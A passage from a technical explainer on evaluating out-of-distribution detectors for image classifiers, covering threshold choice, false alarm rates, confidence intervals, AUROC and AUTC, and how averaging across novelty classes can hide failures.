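2. Choose the threshold that best separates held-out digits from clothes.
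3. Keep that threshold and measure how accurately it separates new digits from letters.

The researchers repeated this for every suitable combination of their datasets, which gave 308 experiments per method. They always used equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The most direct approach, a network trained to tell ID pictures from one set of OOD pictures, gave the clearest result. It was almost perfect when the test pictures came from the same two datasets, but its average accuracy fell to 68% with a third dataset. It had learned to recognise the particular OOD set, which was of limited use for anything else.

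Methods with more freedom to adapt to the tuning data, such as those that tune a whole network rather than a single threshold, generally lost more accuracy. ODIN did best on the larger and more varied pictures, but its average accuracy was below 80%.

These detectors are old, so their accuracy figures are mostly of historical interest, but the argument for a third dataset doesn't depend on them. In OD-test, the tester has to fix the threshold before seeing the final dataset, so the test also checks the threshold, which AUROC doesn't.

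The average over 308 combinations is a weakness because it would hide differences between novelty classes. For example, a threshold tuned on noise may work well on blur but badly on unseen objects. A tester with several novelty classes can instead make a grid with the tuning class in the rows and the test class in the columns. The diagonal shows how well the detector handles a class it was tuned for, and the other cells show how well it handles classes it wasn't tuned for.

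### Four monitors tuned to catch CIFAR-10

Azeem and colleagues' results for MNIST show how much a threshold matters. They tuned four monitors with Monitizer, which searches for the settings that catch the most pictures of a chosen class while accepting a required share of ID inputs. They chose CIFAR-10 as the class and required each monitor to accept at least 70% of ordinary digits. The final test used different pictures from the same class.

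The table shows the share of inputs that raised an alarm. The top row is the false alarm rate, which should be low, and the other rows are detection rates.

| Input | Gaussian | Energy | ODIN | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits | 28.9% | 3.3% | 16.8% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.0% | 17.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| KMNIST | 91.0% | 31.0% | 15.0% | 1.0% |
| Inverted digits | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
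| Changed contrast | 43.1% | 2.4% | 17.6% | 8.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 28.6% | 7.8% | 19.1% | 9.3% |
| Blur | 20.2% | 5.5% | 18.3% | 9.7% |
| Adversarial examples (FGSM) | 76.0% | 62.9% | 13.1% | 16.0% |

The Gaussian monitor has the highest detection rate in every row, but it also raises a false alarm on 28.9% of ordinary digits, which makes high detection rates easier to reach. A monitor that raised an alarm on 28.9% of pictures at random would detect about 28.9% of every class.

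By that standard, the Gaussian monitor detects CIFAR-10, KMNIST and inverted digits very well. Its 28.6% on noise is no better than chance, and its 20.2% on blur is worse than chance. It rates blurred digits as more normal than sharp ones, possibly because blurring removes quirks of handwriting and brings the neurons' values closer to their averages.

We need the top row's rates for ordinary digits to judge how well each monitor detects noise. ODIN flags 19.1% of noisy digits but also 16.8% of ordinary ones, so the noise made little difference to it. The energy monitor flags only 7.8% of noisy digits, but that is more than twice its rate for ordinary digits.

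To compare the monitors properly, a tester has to set them to the same false alarm rate. The published table has only one threshold per monitor, but it allows a rough estimate. Suppose the energy monitor also raised an alarm at random on 26.5% of the inputs it would otherwise accept. Its false alarm rate would rise from 3.3% to 28.9%, the same as the Gaussian monitor's. It would then catch about 32% of noisy digits and 30% of blurred ones, more than the Gaussian monitor does. It would catch about 73% of adversarial examples, compared with the Gaussian monitor's 76%, and 39% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 99%.

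The calculation is enough to show that false alarms explain the Gaussian monitor's lead on noise and blur, but not its lead on CIFAR-10. In practice, lowering the threshold would make more sense than raising alarms at random, and it would give different figures.

### Changing what the monitors look for

Azeem and colleagues then tuned the monitors to catch KMNIST's Japanese characters, again while accepting at least 70% of ordinary digits. The Gaussian monitor no longer led in every class. The energy monitor caught more noisy, blurred and rotated digits than the Gaussian monitor, which remained ahead on KMNIST, FashionMNIST and inverted digits. The Box monitor did best on noise and most of the other alterations, though it had previously done no better than chance on nearly all of them.

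Two other things changed besides the tuning class, so it may not explain all of these differences. Azeem and colleagues had first tuned the energy monitor and ODIN by random search, but this time they used grid search, which tries evenly spaced settings. The energy monitor also now accepted fewer ordinary digits than the Gaussian monitor did, so its better results on noise may come partly from extra false alarms, as the Gaussian monitor's had before.

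Tuning for several classes at once doesn't always require favoring one over another. Azeem and colleagues tuned the energy monitor for CIFAR-10 and KMNIST together and varied the weight given to each. The search produced the same balance every time except when CIFAR-10 had all the weight. In that case, the monitor accepted more ordinary digits but caught fewer of KMNIST's Japanese characters.

Anyone who publishes a detection rate should therefore also report the tuning class, the search method and the false alarm rate. Without them, a reader can't tell whether one monitor is better than another or was just tuned for the right class.

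### How far to trust a detection rate

The energy monitor caught 17% of the CIFAR-10 pictures. If there were 100 of them, as the whole-number rates suggest, the usual 95% confidence interval is:

$$0.17 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.17 \times 0.83}{100}} = 0.17 \pm 0.074$$

The true rate is therefore probably between about 10% and 24%. This range is wide, but it is narrow enough to show that the energy monitor does much worse than the Gaussian monitor on CIFAR-10.

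The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100% because it uses the measured rate to estimate how much the rate could vary by chance. It gives the Box monitor's 0% on CIFAR-10 a margin of error of zero, and the Gaussian monitor's 99% an impossible upper limit of 101%.

The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, avoids both problems. It asks which true rates could plausibly have produced the measured one, and it calculates the chance variation from those rates instead:

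$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the measured rate, $n$ is the number of pictures and $z$ is 1.96.

| Detected out of 100 | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% |
| 17 | 9.6% to 24.4% | 10.9% to 25.5% |
| 99 | 97.0% to 101.0% | 94.6% to 99.8% |

When a detector catches none of the 100 pictures, a simpler rule gives the limit of about 3% mentioned earlier. If the true detection rate is $p$, the chance of missing all $n$ pictures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives roughly $3/n$, which is slightly lower than the Wilson figure because it allows for error in only one direction. The same rule applies to misses, so a tester would need about 3,000 dangerous inputs without a miss to show that a monitor misses fewer than one in a thousand.

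When two monitors are tested on the same pictures, it's better to compare them by counting the pictures that only one of them caught, because comparing their separate intervals wastes information. If monitor A caught 12 pictures that B missed, and B caught 2 that A missed, a split that uneven is unlikely to be luck, even if the two intervals overlap.

### One threshold for every class

A monitor in use can't change its threshold to suit the next input, because nobody knows what it will be. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, point out that tests often ignore this and treat each OOD dataset as a separate problem with its own threshold.

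FPR95 has this fault in the version that sets the threshold to catch 95% of OOD inputs. That threshold changes from one novelty class to the next, so no single monitor could achieve all the published results at once. The version that sets the threshold to accept 95% of ID inputs avoids the fault, because its threshold is the same for every class.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared two detectors for CIFAR-10 with a fixed threshold. One was ODIN. The other was SNGP, which builds a sense of distance into the network so that unfamiliar inputs get more uncertain answers. They set the threshold in two ways. One used only CIFAR-10 and allowed 5% false alarms. The other used CIFAR-100 as a tuning class and made the false alarm rate equal to the miss rate. They then tested both detectors on three other datasets:

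| Detector | Threshold set on | False alarms | TinyImageNet missed | LSUN missed | SVHN missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 4.3% | 11.4% | 50.9% |
| ODIN | CIFAR-100 | 19.6% | 0.5% | 1.9% | 17.0% |
| SNGP | CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 14.1% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| SNGP | CIFAR-100 | 16.2% | 3.2% | 0.9% | 0.8% |

At a 5% false alarm rate, ODIN is the better detector for TinyImageNet but a very poor one for SVHN, where it misses half of the house numbers. Tuning the threshold on CIFAR-100 prevents most of the misses but makes false alarms three to four times as common, because CIFAR-100 is so close to CIFAR-10 that detecting its images requires a very sensitive threshold.

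Setting the threshold on ID data is usually better because it doesn't require guessing which novel inputs will appear. The tester needs ID pictures that neither the network nor the detector has learned from, because networks tend to be more confident about pictures they trained on. The tester also needs many of them, because with only 1,000 pictures, a measured false alarm rate of 5% has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, and a rate of 1% has a margin of about 0.6 points, more than half the rate itself.

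The right false alarm rate depends heavily on how rare OOD inputs are. Suppose the Gaussian monitor from the MNIST test checks 10,000 pictures, of which 100 come from CIFAR-10. It catches 99 of those, but it also flags about 2,860 of the 9,900 digits, so only about one alarm in 30 is justified. People would soon stop paying attention to it. If it caught the same 99 pictures but flagged only 1% of the digits, half of the alarms would be justified. The requirement to accept 70% of digits was convenient for a demonstration, but it is too low for most real systems.

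### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for ranking detectors. For the same reason, it can't show how a detector will do at the threshold someone actually uses. Take two invented detectors:

- Detector A scores 80% of OOD inputs above every ID input, and the other 20% below every ID input.
- Detector B scores every OOD input above 80% of ID inputs, and below the other 20%.

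In both cases, a random OOD input has an 80% chance of scoring higher than a random ID input, so both detectors have an AUROC of 0.80. At a false alarm rate of 5%, A catches 80% of OOD inputs and B catches none. At 20%, A still catches 80% and B catches all of them, so the better choice depends on how many false alarms the tester can accept.

ODIN's result on SVHN is a real example of the same problem. The detector missed half of the pictures at a 5% false alarm rate, even though its AUROC of 89.90 sounds respectable.

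Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also object that AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure how far apart the two groups are. If every ID input scores 0.49 and every OOD input scores 0.51, AUROC is a perfect 1, but a threshold of 0.48 would flag everything and one of 0.52 would flag nothing. They prefer a detector with a wide gap between the groups, because a slightly wrong threshold would then do little harm.

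### AUTC

To reward a wide gap, they propose the area under the threshold curve, or AUTC. It requires scores between 0 and 1. The tester moves the threshold from 0 to 1, plots the false alarm rate and the miss rate at each point, and averages the areas under the two curves:

$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{\text{area under false alarm rate} + \text{area under miss rate}}{2}$$

A lower value is better. It is 0 if every ID input scores 0 and every OOD input scores 1, and about 0.5 for a detector that can't tell them apart.

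The areas have a simple meaning. An ID input with a score of 0.3 causes a false alarm at every threshold from 0 to 0.3, so it adds 0.3 to the total, and the area under the false alarm curve is just the average ID score. An OOD input with a score of 0.7 goes undetected at every threshold from 0.7 to 1, so it also adds 0.3. This gives

$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1 - (\bar s_{\text{OOD}} - \bar s_{\text{ID}})}{2}$$

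where $\bar s$ is the average score of each group. AUTC therefore depends only on the gap between the two averages. It contains no direct information about how much the groups overlap.

For example, when the ten scores used earlier to explain AUROC are divided by 10, the ID scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, and average 0.38. The OOD scores are 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, and average 0.72. The AUTC is 0.33. The detector that gives every ID input 0.49 and every OOD input 0.51 has a much worse AUTC of 0.49, even though it makes no mistakes at a threshold of 0.50 and the first detector makes some at every threshold.

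Rescaling the scores also changes AUTC. If a tester squeezes the ten scores into the range from 0.45 to 0.55, AUTC rises from 0.33 to 0.48. The order of the inputs hasn't changed, so a threshold rescaled in the same way would produce the same alarms. Energy scores and Mahalanobis distances aren't confined to the range from 0 to 1, so a tester has to rescale them, and the choice of method affects the result. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that AUTC is sensitive to such changes.

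In their own experiment on TinyImageNet, the detector with the better AUTC misses more pictures. SNGP has the better AUTC, 26.4% against ODIN's 33.6%, but when both detectors are set to 5% false alarms, SNGP misses 14.1% of the pictures and ODIN misses 4.3%. A wide gap is most useful when someone sets the threshold by eye or when the scores drift after the monitor goes into use. If the tester sets the threshold from a good sample of ID scores, a narrow gap matters much less, because the threshold adapts to the scale of the scores.

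Humblot-Renaux and colleagues leave open whether a wider gap makes a detector more reliable on new kinds of input. They recommend reporting AUTC together with the false alarm and miss rates at one fixed threshold, chosen without any of the OOD datasets used in the final test.

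## What an average over novelty classes hides

A test on eight novelty classes gives eight AUROCs and eight detection rates for each detector, and most readers want fewer numbers. The tester can average the class results, or pool all the OOD inputs and score them as one group. Pooling also averages the class results, but with weights the tester may not have chosen.

### Pooling is a weighted average

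Suppose a test has $N$ ID inputs and $n$ OOD inputs, of which $n_k$ belong to class $k$. Let $C_k$ be the number of pairs in which an input from class $k$ scores higher than an ID input, with ties counted as half. AUROC is the share of pairs that the detector ranks correctly, so

$$\text{AUROC}_k = \frac{C_k}{N\,n_k}, \qquad \text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\sum_k C_k}{N\,n} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\text{AUROC}_k$$

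The overall AUROC weights each novelty class by its number of inputs. In the earlier ten-score example, the ID scores were 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and the OOD scores were 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10. Suppose 4 and 6 came from noise and the other three OOD scores from unseen objects. The AUROC is then 7/10 = 0.70 for noise and 14/15 = 0.93 for objects. Weighting these by 2/5 and 3/5 gives 0.84, the same as counting all 25 pairs.

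The same detector, with its AUROC in each class unchanged, would have a pooled AUROC of 0.72 if noise made up 90% of the OOD inputs and 0.91 if objects did.

The detection rate at a fixed threshold works the same way. At a threshold of 5, the detector catches one of the two noise inputs and all three objects, so its overall detection rate is $\tfrac{2}{5}\times 50\% + \tfrac{3}{5}\times 100\% = 80\%$. FPR95 also works this way when the tester sets the threshold on ID inputs, but not when the tester sets it to catch 95% of OOD inputs, because the pooled group then has a different threshold from each class.

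The formula for AUROC also requires every class to share one ID set. Suppose class A has an ID input scoring 1 and an OOD input scoring 2, while class B has an ID input scoring 3 and an OOD input scoring 4. Each class has an AUROC of 1. But A's OOD input (2) scores below B's ID input (3), so pooling the classes lowers the AUROC to 0.75.

Plain accuracy depends on one more ratio, that of ID to OOD inputs. If a share $\pi$ of all inputs is OOD, the detection rate is $d$ and the false alarm rate is $f$, then

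$$\text{accuracy} = \pi d + (1-\pi)(1-f)$$

With the ten scores, a threshold of 3 gives $d = 100\%$ and $f = 40\%$, and a threshold of 8 gives $d = 40\%$ and $f = 0\%$. The lower threshold is more accurate when half the inputs are OOD (80% against 70%), but the higher one is more accurate when only one input in a hundred is OOD (99.4% against 60.4%). Humblot-Renaux and colleagues note that the area under the precision-recall curve, another common score, also depends on the number of inputs in each group.

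AUROC doesn't depend on the ratio of ID to OOD inputs, which is one reason it is popular. But a pooled AUROC depends on the mix of novelty classes within the OOD group, and a plain average of AUROCs across test sets depends on how many test sets represent each class.

### Twelve test sets for one MNIST network

Azeem and colleagues published the AUROCs of 19 monitors on 12 test sets, all for one network trained on MNIST digits. The table below shows five of the monitors. MaxLogit uses the network's highest logit as its score, and GradNorm uses the size of the network's gradients. The last row is calculated from the rounded figures above it and is not a published result.

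| Test set | Energy | ReAct | GradNorm | MaxLogit | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 65 | 56 | 89 | 35 | 48 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 59 | 56 | 76 | 41 | 45 |
| Contrast | 41 | 51 | 20 | 59 | 44 |
| Blur | 64 | 49 | 88 | 36 | 53 |
| Colour inversion | 21 | 92 | 0 | 79 | 0 |
| Rotation | 61 | 59 | 79 | 39 | 43 |
| Light | 43 | 51 | 27 | 56 | 46 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 | 86 | 0 | 25 | 6 |
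| SVHN | 91 | 92 | 63 | 9 | 6 |
| FashionMNIST | 78 | 80 | 60 | 22 | 14 |
| KMNIST | 82 | 84 | 84 | 18 | 16 |
| Adversarial examples (FGSM) | 94 | 87 | 100 | 6 | 21 |
| Mean (calculated) | 64.5 | 70.3 | 57.2 | 35.4 | 28.5 |

ReAct beats Energy by almost six points on average, which would count as a clear improvement in most papers, but the lead comes from one set, inverted digits, where ReAct scores 92 and Energy 21. Without that set, the means are 68.3 for ReAct and 68.5 for Energy, which is a tie given that the published figures are whole numbers.

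The difference on inverted digits probably comes from how the two methods handle large activations. An inverted digit is almost entirely white, so it may produce unusually large activations and therefore large logits, which give it an energy score typical of familiar inputs. ReAct clips the largest activations before computing the logits.

Those six points matter only if inverted digits can reach the network. If they can, ReAct is much safer. But one line of code that checks the picture's average brightness would probably catch them too, and the choice between the two monitors would then depend on the other eleven sets.

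Grouping the sets changes the averages again. Five of the 12 sets are perturbations, so a plain mean gives perturbations 42% of the weight. Averaging within each of Monitizer's six classes first, and then across the classes, cuts their share to 17%. These figures are also calculated:

| Class | Test sets | Energy | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | 5 | 46.0 | 60.4 |
| Noise | 2 | 62.0 | 56.0 |
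| Wrong prediction | 1 | 94.0 | 87.0 |
| Unseen object | 2 | 80.0 | 82.0 |
| Unseen environment | 1 | 91.0 | 92.0 |
| New world | 1 | 75.0 | 86.0 |
| Mean of the six classes | | 74.7 | 77.2 |

Energy gains ten points and ReAct seven, and ReAct's lead shrinks from 5.8 to 2.6.

Pooling would move the averages the other way. Given the rounded detection rates mentioned earlier, it is plausible that each of the eight generated sets holds 10,000 altered digits and each of the four collected sets holds 100 pictures. In that case, the generated sets would have 99.5% of the weight, and the pooled AUROCs would be 56.1 for Energy and 62.7 for ReAct. Someone could therefore report Energy's result as 56, 65 or 75 with correct arithmetic each time.

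Two detectors with equal averages may perform alike on every dataset or be better on different ones, and only the separate scores show which. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) compares detectors on five OOD sets often used with ImageNet. Energy and ReAct both average 87.95, and their AUROCs never differ by more than 0.01 on any set, so ReAct's clipping apparently changed almost nothing in that test. ViM and another detector, GEN, also have nearly equal averages, 90.31 and 90.17, but GEN is four points better on the hardest set and ViM is better on the other four sets.

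### When an AUROC is near zero

An average of AUROCs assumes that a higher detector score always means a more novel input. The Gaussian monitor's AUROC was 0 on inverted digits and 6 on CIFAR-10, while a useless detector would get about 50. The monitor therefore separated both classes from normal digits almost perfectly, but it rated the digits as more novel. Either its method really does rate these pictures as more normal than digits, or someone reversed the sign of its score.

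The MaxLogit column is the easiest to check. The energy score uses $\log\sum_i e^{z_i}$, which lies between the highest logit and that logit plus $\log K$, where $K$ is the number of labels. For ten digits, $\log K$ is only 2.3, so Energy and MaxLogit should usually rank pictures in a similar order. In the published table, however, their AUROCs add up to 99 or 100 on every test set, as happens when two scores give almost the same order but one is reversed.

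To find out which one, a tester can use the thresholded results from the previous section. Every OOD input that raises an alarm scores higher than every ID input that doesn't, so

$$\text{AUROC} \ge d\,(1-f)$$

The tuned energy monitor caught 62.9% of adversarial examples with 3.3% false alarms, so its AUROC on them must be at least 61%. That is consistent with Energy's AUROC of 94% and suggests that MaxLogit's 6% is the reversed figure.

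The Gaussian column fails the same check. In the threshold test, the Gaussian monitor caught 99% of CIFAR-10 pictures and all inverted digits, with a false-alarm rate of 28.9%. Its AUROC should therefore have been at least 70 on CIFAR-10 and 71 on inverted digits, but the table lists 6 and 0. Azeem and colleagues tuned the monitor for the threshold test, not the AUROC test, which could explain a modest difference but is much less likely to explain one this large.

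Subtracting each value in the Gaussian monitor's column from 100 gives 94 on CIFAR-10, 100 on inverted digits and 47 on blur. These values fit the thresholded results well, including the odd finding that blurred digits raised fewer alarms than sharp ones. The monitor's mean would rise from 28.5 to 71.5, slightly above ReAct's.

Some low scores are real weaknesses rather than sign errors. GradNorm has an AUROC of 0 on inverted digits and CIFAR-10 but 100 on adversarial examples, so reversing its sign would fix the first two results but ruin the third. A tester must choose one direction for the whole monitor before looking at the test classes, because a monitor in use can't change direction to suit an input whose class is unknown. Energy's 21 on inverted digits is also a real weakness, since its other results show that its sign is right.

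The highest calculated means in the table, 77.5 and 77.3, belong to two versions of the Mahalanobis detector, and even these depend on the hardware. Azeem and colleagues found that both detectors gave very different results on an ordinary processor than on a graphics card. Rounding differences of about one part in a million caused large changes in the matrix that describes the spread of the training features. On the ordinary processor, the two means fell to 48.8 and 48.3, and the AUROC on inverted digits fell from 100 to 12 for both. It is therefore worth rerunning a surprising result on different hardware before including it in an average.

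### Other ways to summarise the classes

Since the mean depends so much on one set, a tester might look for a sturdier summary. Here are several for Energy and ReAct, all calculated from the 12 published AUROCs:

| Summary | Energy | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of 12 sets | 64.5 | 70.3 |
| Mean of six classes | 74.7 | 77.2 |
| Median set | 64.5 | 69.5 |
| Worst set | 21 | 49 |
| Sets below 50 | 3 | 1 |
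| Sets below 60 | 4 | 6 |

ReAct wins on every summary except the last.

When any blind spot is dangerous, the score on the worst set is the natural one to report. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting a worst case for a closely related problem, in which the ID data change instead of the novelty class. They tested seven detectors for CLIP on 17 kinds of ID data. One of them, GL-MCM, had an average FPR95 of 38.1%, but every detector reached 89% or more on at least one kind of ID data.

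That last figure also shows the weakness of worst-case reporting. If every detector fails somewhere, the worst case is a good reason not to trust any of them but gives little help in choosing one. It can also favor a detector for the wrong reason, because the lowest score may come from the most contaminated test set. All nine detectors in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* do worst on the hard half of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, one of the more contaminated sets in the audit by Bitterwolf and colleagues. A small test set can also produce the lowest score by chance.

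The class-balanced mean prevents five perturbation sets from outweighing one new-world set. De la Jara and colleagues similarly count the related parts of DomainNet, a large collection, as one unit, which reduces their 17 kinds of ID data to 13. But the result depends on how datasets are assigned to classes. Moving FashionMNIST, a borderline case, from unseen objects to the new world cuts ReAct's lead over Energy from 2.6 to 1.8 points. Balancing can also give a small class a lot of influence; for example, SVHN alone then has a sixth of the weight. The mean within a class can hide failures too. Energy scores 21 on inverted digits, but its mean for perturbations is 46.

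If the tester knows roughly what the monitor will meet, the best weights are the expected shares of each class. In the earlier comparison of ODIN and SNGP at 5% false alarms, ODIN did better on TinyImageNet but worse on LSUN and SVHN. With equal weights, the average miss rate is 22.2% for ODIN and 8.0% for SNGP. But if 90% of novel inputs resembled TinyImageNet and the rest were split evenly between the other two, ODIN would miss 7.0% and SNGP 13.2%. The two detectors tie when the TinyImageNet share is about 73%, so a tester can choose between them without an exact forecast if there is reason to think the share is well above or below that. Expected shares reflect only frequency, so a rare class that could kill someone would get almost no weight. The tester should therefore multiply each share by how much harm a miss would do, or set a separate minimum for that class.

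Counting the classes that score below a minimum keeps a very good result on one class from making up for a very bad result on another. But the minimum is also a choice, and it can change which detector looks better. In the table above, ReAct has fewer failures than Energy with a minimum of 50 but more with a minimum of 60. The tester should choose the minimum before seeing the results, preferably based on what the application needs.

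Counting the settings in which a detector exceeds a threshold is especially useful when averages are all close to chance. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for networks that predict the properties of materials, has 264 test settings. Its best unsupervised detector has a mean AUROC of 0.531 and exceeds 0.55 in only 13.5% of the settings. A supervised method raises the mean to 0.543 and exceeds 0.55 in 16.4% of the settings, but its median is still close to chance. The higher mean comes from a few settings where the method works rather than from a small improvement everywhere.

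### Reporting all 64 classes

NINCO, the ImageNet test set that Bitterwolf and colleagues cleaned by hand, is large enough to show the whole spread of results. They measured FPR95 separately for each of its 64 classes. The combination with the lowest mean FPR95, a ViT with the Mahalanobis detector, averaged 27.5%.

On average, the detector misses about a quarter of the pictures in a class, but by a count from the published results, only nine classes are within ten points of that mean. The miss rate (FPR95) is below 10% for 29 classes and above 50% for 17, and the median is about 15%.

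| NINCO class | Pictures accepted as normal | Similar ImageNet label |
|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | 98% | Sea lion |
| Cat-faced spider | 91% | Barn spider |
| Donuts | 84% | Bagel |
| Chicken quesadilla | 73% | Burrito |
| Spaghetti bolognese | 69% | Carbonara |

At the other end, the detector caught every gramophone and every Mexican lime cactus. The fur seals are hard for people too, but the pictures contain enough information to identify most of them. A ViT trained on ImageNet-21K, which has a fur seal label, named 92% of them correctly.

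Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the distribution of FPR95 across classes. For each value on the horizontal axis, the curve shows the share of classes with an FPR95 at or below it. The area above the curve equals the mean FPR95, so the plot still includes the mean. It also shows which classes account for an improvement. On the same ViT, replacing maximum softmax probability with MaxLogit lowers the mean from 51.9% to 37.8%, but most of the gain comes from classes that were already easier to detect.

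The curve doesn't name the classes, however, so two detectors could have the same curve and miss completely different classes. It also can't show which classes got worse. With MaxLogit, the share of accepted pictures fell from 76% to 12% for the redbreast sunfish but rose from 68% to 88% for a tree-kangaroo and from 76% to 91% for an eel-like salamander. Anyone monitoring a wildlife camera would want these per-class results, so Bitterwolf and colleagues also ask researchers to publish them.

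Bitterwolf and colleagues leave very simple inputs out of the mean. Their 17 unit tests consist of artificial pictures, such as plain black or white rectangles, coloured stripes and noise, which any good detector should catch. A detector fails a unit test if it accepts more than 10% of the pictures, and they report the number of failures alongside the mean.

On the same ViT, ViM has a mean FPR95 of 32.6% on NINCO, much better than the 51.9% of maximum softmax probability. But ViM accepts every plain white picture and 46% of plain grey ones, while maximum softmax probability accepts none of either. Adding white pictures to the mean as a 65th class would raise ViM's score only to 33.6%, even though ViM fails on them completely and a faulty camera could easily produce them.

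### When one number is enough

Averages are still useful for narrowing a long list of candidates. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested 11 detection methods on 26 networks, which makes 286 combinations and, with 64 classes each, more than 18,000 results. That is too many to compare one by one, so a tester can reasonably use the mean to pick five or ten combinations and then compare those class by class.

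Averages are also less affected by sampling error than the rates for single classes. Most NINCO classes have about 100 pictures, so a detection rate of 50% on one class has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Over 64 classes, these errors largely cancel, and the margin for the Mahalanobis detector's mean is about one point.

Whether an equal-weight average is fair depends on the list of classes, as Monitizer's 12 sets and six classes showed. The best argument for an aggregate is that nobody knows what inputs the monitor will receive, so giving each class the same weight seems fair. Bitterwolf and colleagues explain that an equal-weight mean of AUROCs describes an input drawn by picking a class at random and then a picture from that class. The list of classes is also a sample of what could appear. If NINCO's classes were a random selection from a larger collection of similar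 classes, the margin for the 27.5% mean would be about seven points, not one. But Bitterwolf and colleagues chose them for difficulty and variety, and nobody has a list of everything a camera might see from which to draw a fair sample.

An average is safest when the detectors being compared don't trade places. For detectors A and B, the difference between their weighted means is

$$\sum_k w_k\,(A_k - B_k)$$

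If A is better than B in every class, it wins whatever the weights are. Once A is worse in some classes, some set of weights will put B ahead, and the tester should work out how far the weights would have to move. For ViM and GEN, a small change is enough. ViM leads when the hardest of the five sets has 20% of the weight, as in a plain mean, but GEN leads once that set has more than about 23%. Ranking ViM first on this evidence would therefore reflect the choice of datasets as much as a property of the detector.

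Researchers still often use average scores to argue for their detectors. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) acknowledges that its method isn't always the best on individual datasets, but argues that its average performance is competitive and stable. An average is fair evidence that a method is competitive overall, but the claim of stability needs other evidence, such as the score on the worst class or the spread between classes, because a detector can have a stable average and still perform very unevenly across classes.

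### A model results table

A useful report puts the results for each novelty class first and the summaries below them, so that readers can weight the classes to suit their own needs. Above the table, it should state what counts as a miss, which data the tester used to set the threshold and tune the detector, and the false alarm rate for each monitor.

The example below uses invented figures to compare a new monitor on an MNIST network with a baseline, maximum softmax probability. A miss is any OOD picture that raises no alarm, whatever the network answers. The tester set the thresholds for both methods on held-out digits and used none of the OOD sets for tuning. On 10,000 further digits, both had a false alarm rate of 5.1% (95% interval 4.7% to 5.5%). The ranges in the table are Wilson intervals.

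| Novelty class | Test set | Pictures | AUROC, new | Detected, new (95% interval) | Detected, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise | 10,000 | 0.71 | 22% (21–23%) | 20% |
| Perturbation | Blur | 10,000 | 0.55 | 7% (6.5–7.5%) | 9% |
| Perturbation | Colour inversion | 10,000 | 0.21 | 0% (0–0.04%) | 8% |
| Adversarial attack | FGSM | 10,000 | 0.94 | 77% (76–78%) | 71% |
| Unseen object | KMNIST | 1,000 | 0.90 | 64% (61–67%) | 58% |
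| Unseen object | Greek letters | 200 | 0.84 | 51% (44–58%) | 49% |
| Unseen environment | SVHN | 1,000 | 0.93 | 72% (69–75%) | 66% |
| New world | Textures | 1,000 | 0.97 | 88% (86–90%) | 70% |
| Mean of the six classes | | | | 53% | 48% |
| Worst set | | | | 0% (inversion) | 8% (inversion) |
| Sets below 50% | | | | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

The new monitor leads by five points on average and has fewer sets below 50%, but it misses every inverted digit. Lowering the threshold slightly wouldn't help, because the monitor rates most inverted digits as more normal than real digits (AUROC 0.21).

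## Comparing detectors across datasets and networks

Results from one MNIST network are not enough to determine which detector suits another network, because different networks produce different logits and features even when the detector's formula and the test pictures stay the same.

Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues made an early case against universal rankings in *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021). They compared maximum softmax probability, ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, and none was consistently best. They also used simple artificial datasets to show that which detector performs best depends on the structure of the ID and OOD data. Azeem and colleagues cite this work to argue that testers should look at each novelty class separately.

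### From CIFAR to ImageNet

For OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues tested 20 detectors that work on an already trained network. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-label version of ImageNet, and used an existing ResNet-50 for full ImageNet. The table gives the near-OOD AUROC of five detectors, in percent. ASH, the only new one, removes the weaker activations in a late layer and rescales the rest.

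| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 200 labels | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 90.64 | 80.18 | 81.57 | 71.10 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.03 | 80.27 | 83.34 | 76.02 |
| ReAct | 87.11 | 80.77 | 81.87 | 77.38 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.20 | 58.69 | 61.93 | 55.44 |
| ASH | 75.27 | 78.20 | 82.38 | 78.17 |

In rankings counted from the full results, the nearest-neighbour detector fell from first of 20 on CIFAR-10 to 15th of 19 on ImageNet, while ASH rose from 16th to first. The order also depends on the level of novelty. On ImageNet's far-OOD sets, the nearest-neighbour detector scored higher than maximum softmax probability (90.18 against 85.23), but on the near-OOD sets it scored lower.

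The first and last columns differ in both the ID pictures and the network, so comparing them can't show which one changed the ranking. Zhang and colleagues also ran some of the detectors on two transformers trained on ImageNet, which keeps the pictures the same. The Mahalanobis detector's near-OOD AUROC was 79.04 on the ViT, compared with 55.44 on ResNet-50. A tester who had only ResNet-50 would have dropped it as nearly useless, but its score on the ViT was higher than that of any of the 19 detectors on ResNet-50. ASH and ReAct, the two best detectors on ResNet-50, did much worse on the transformers.

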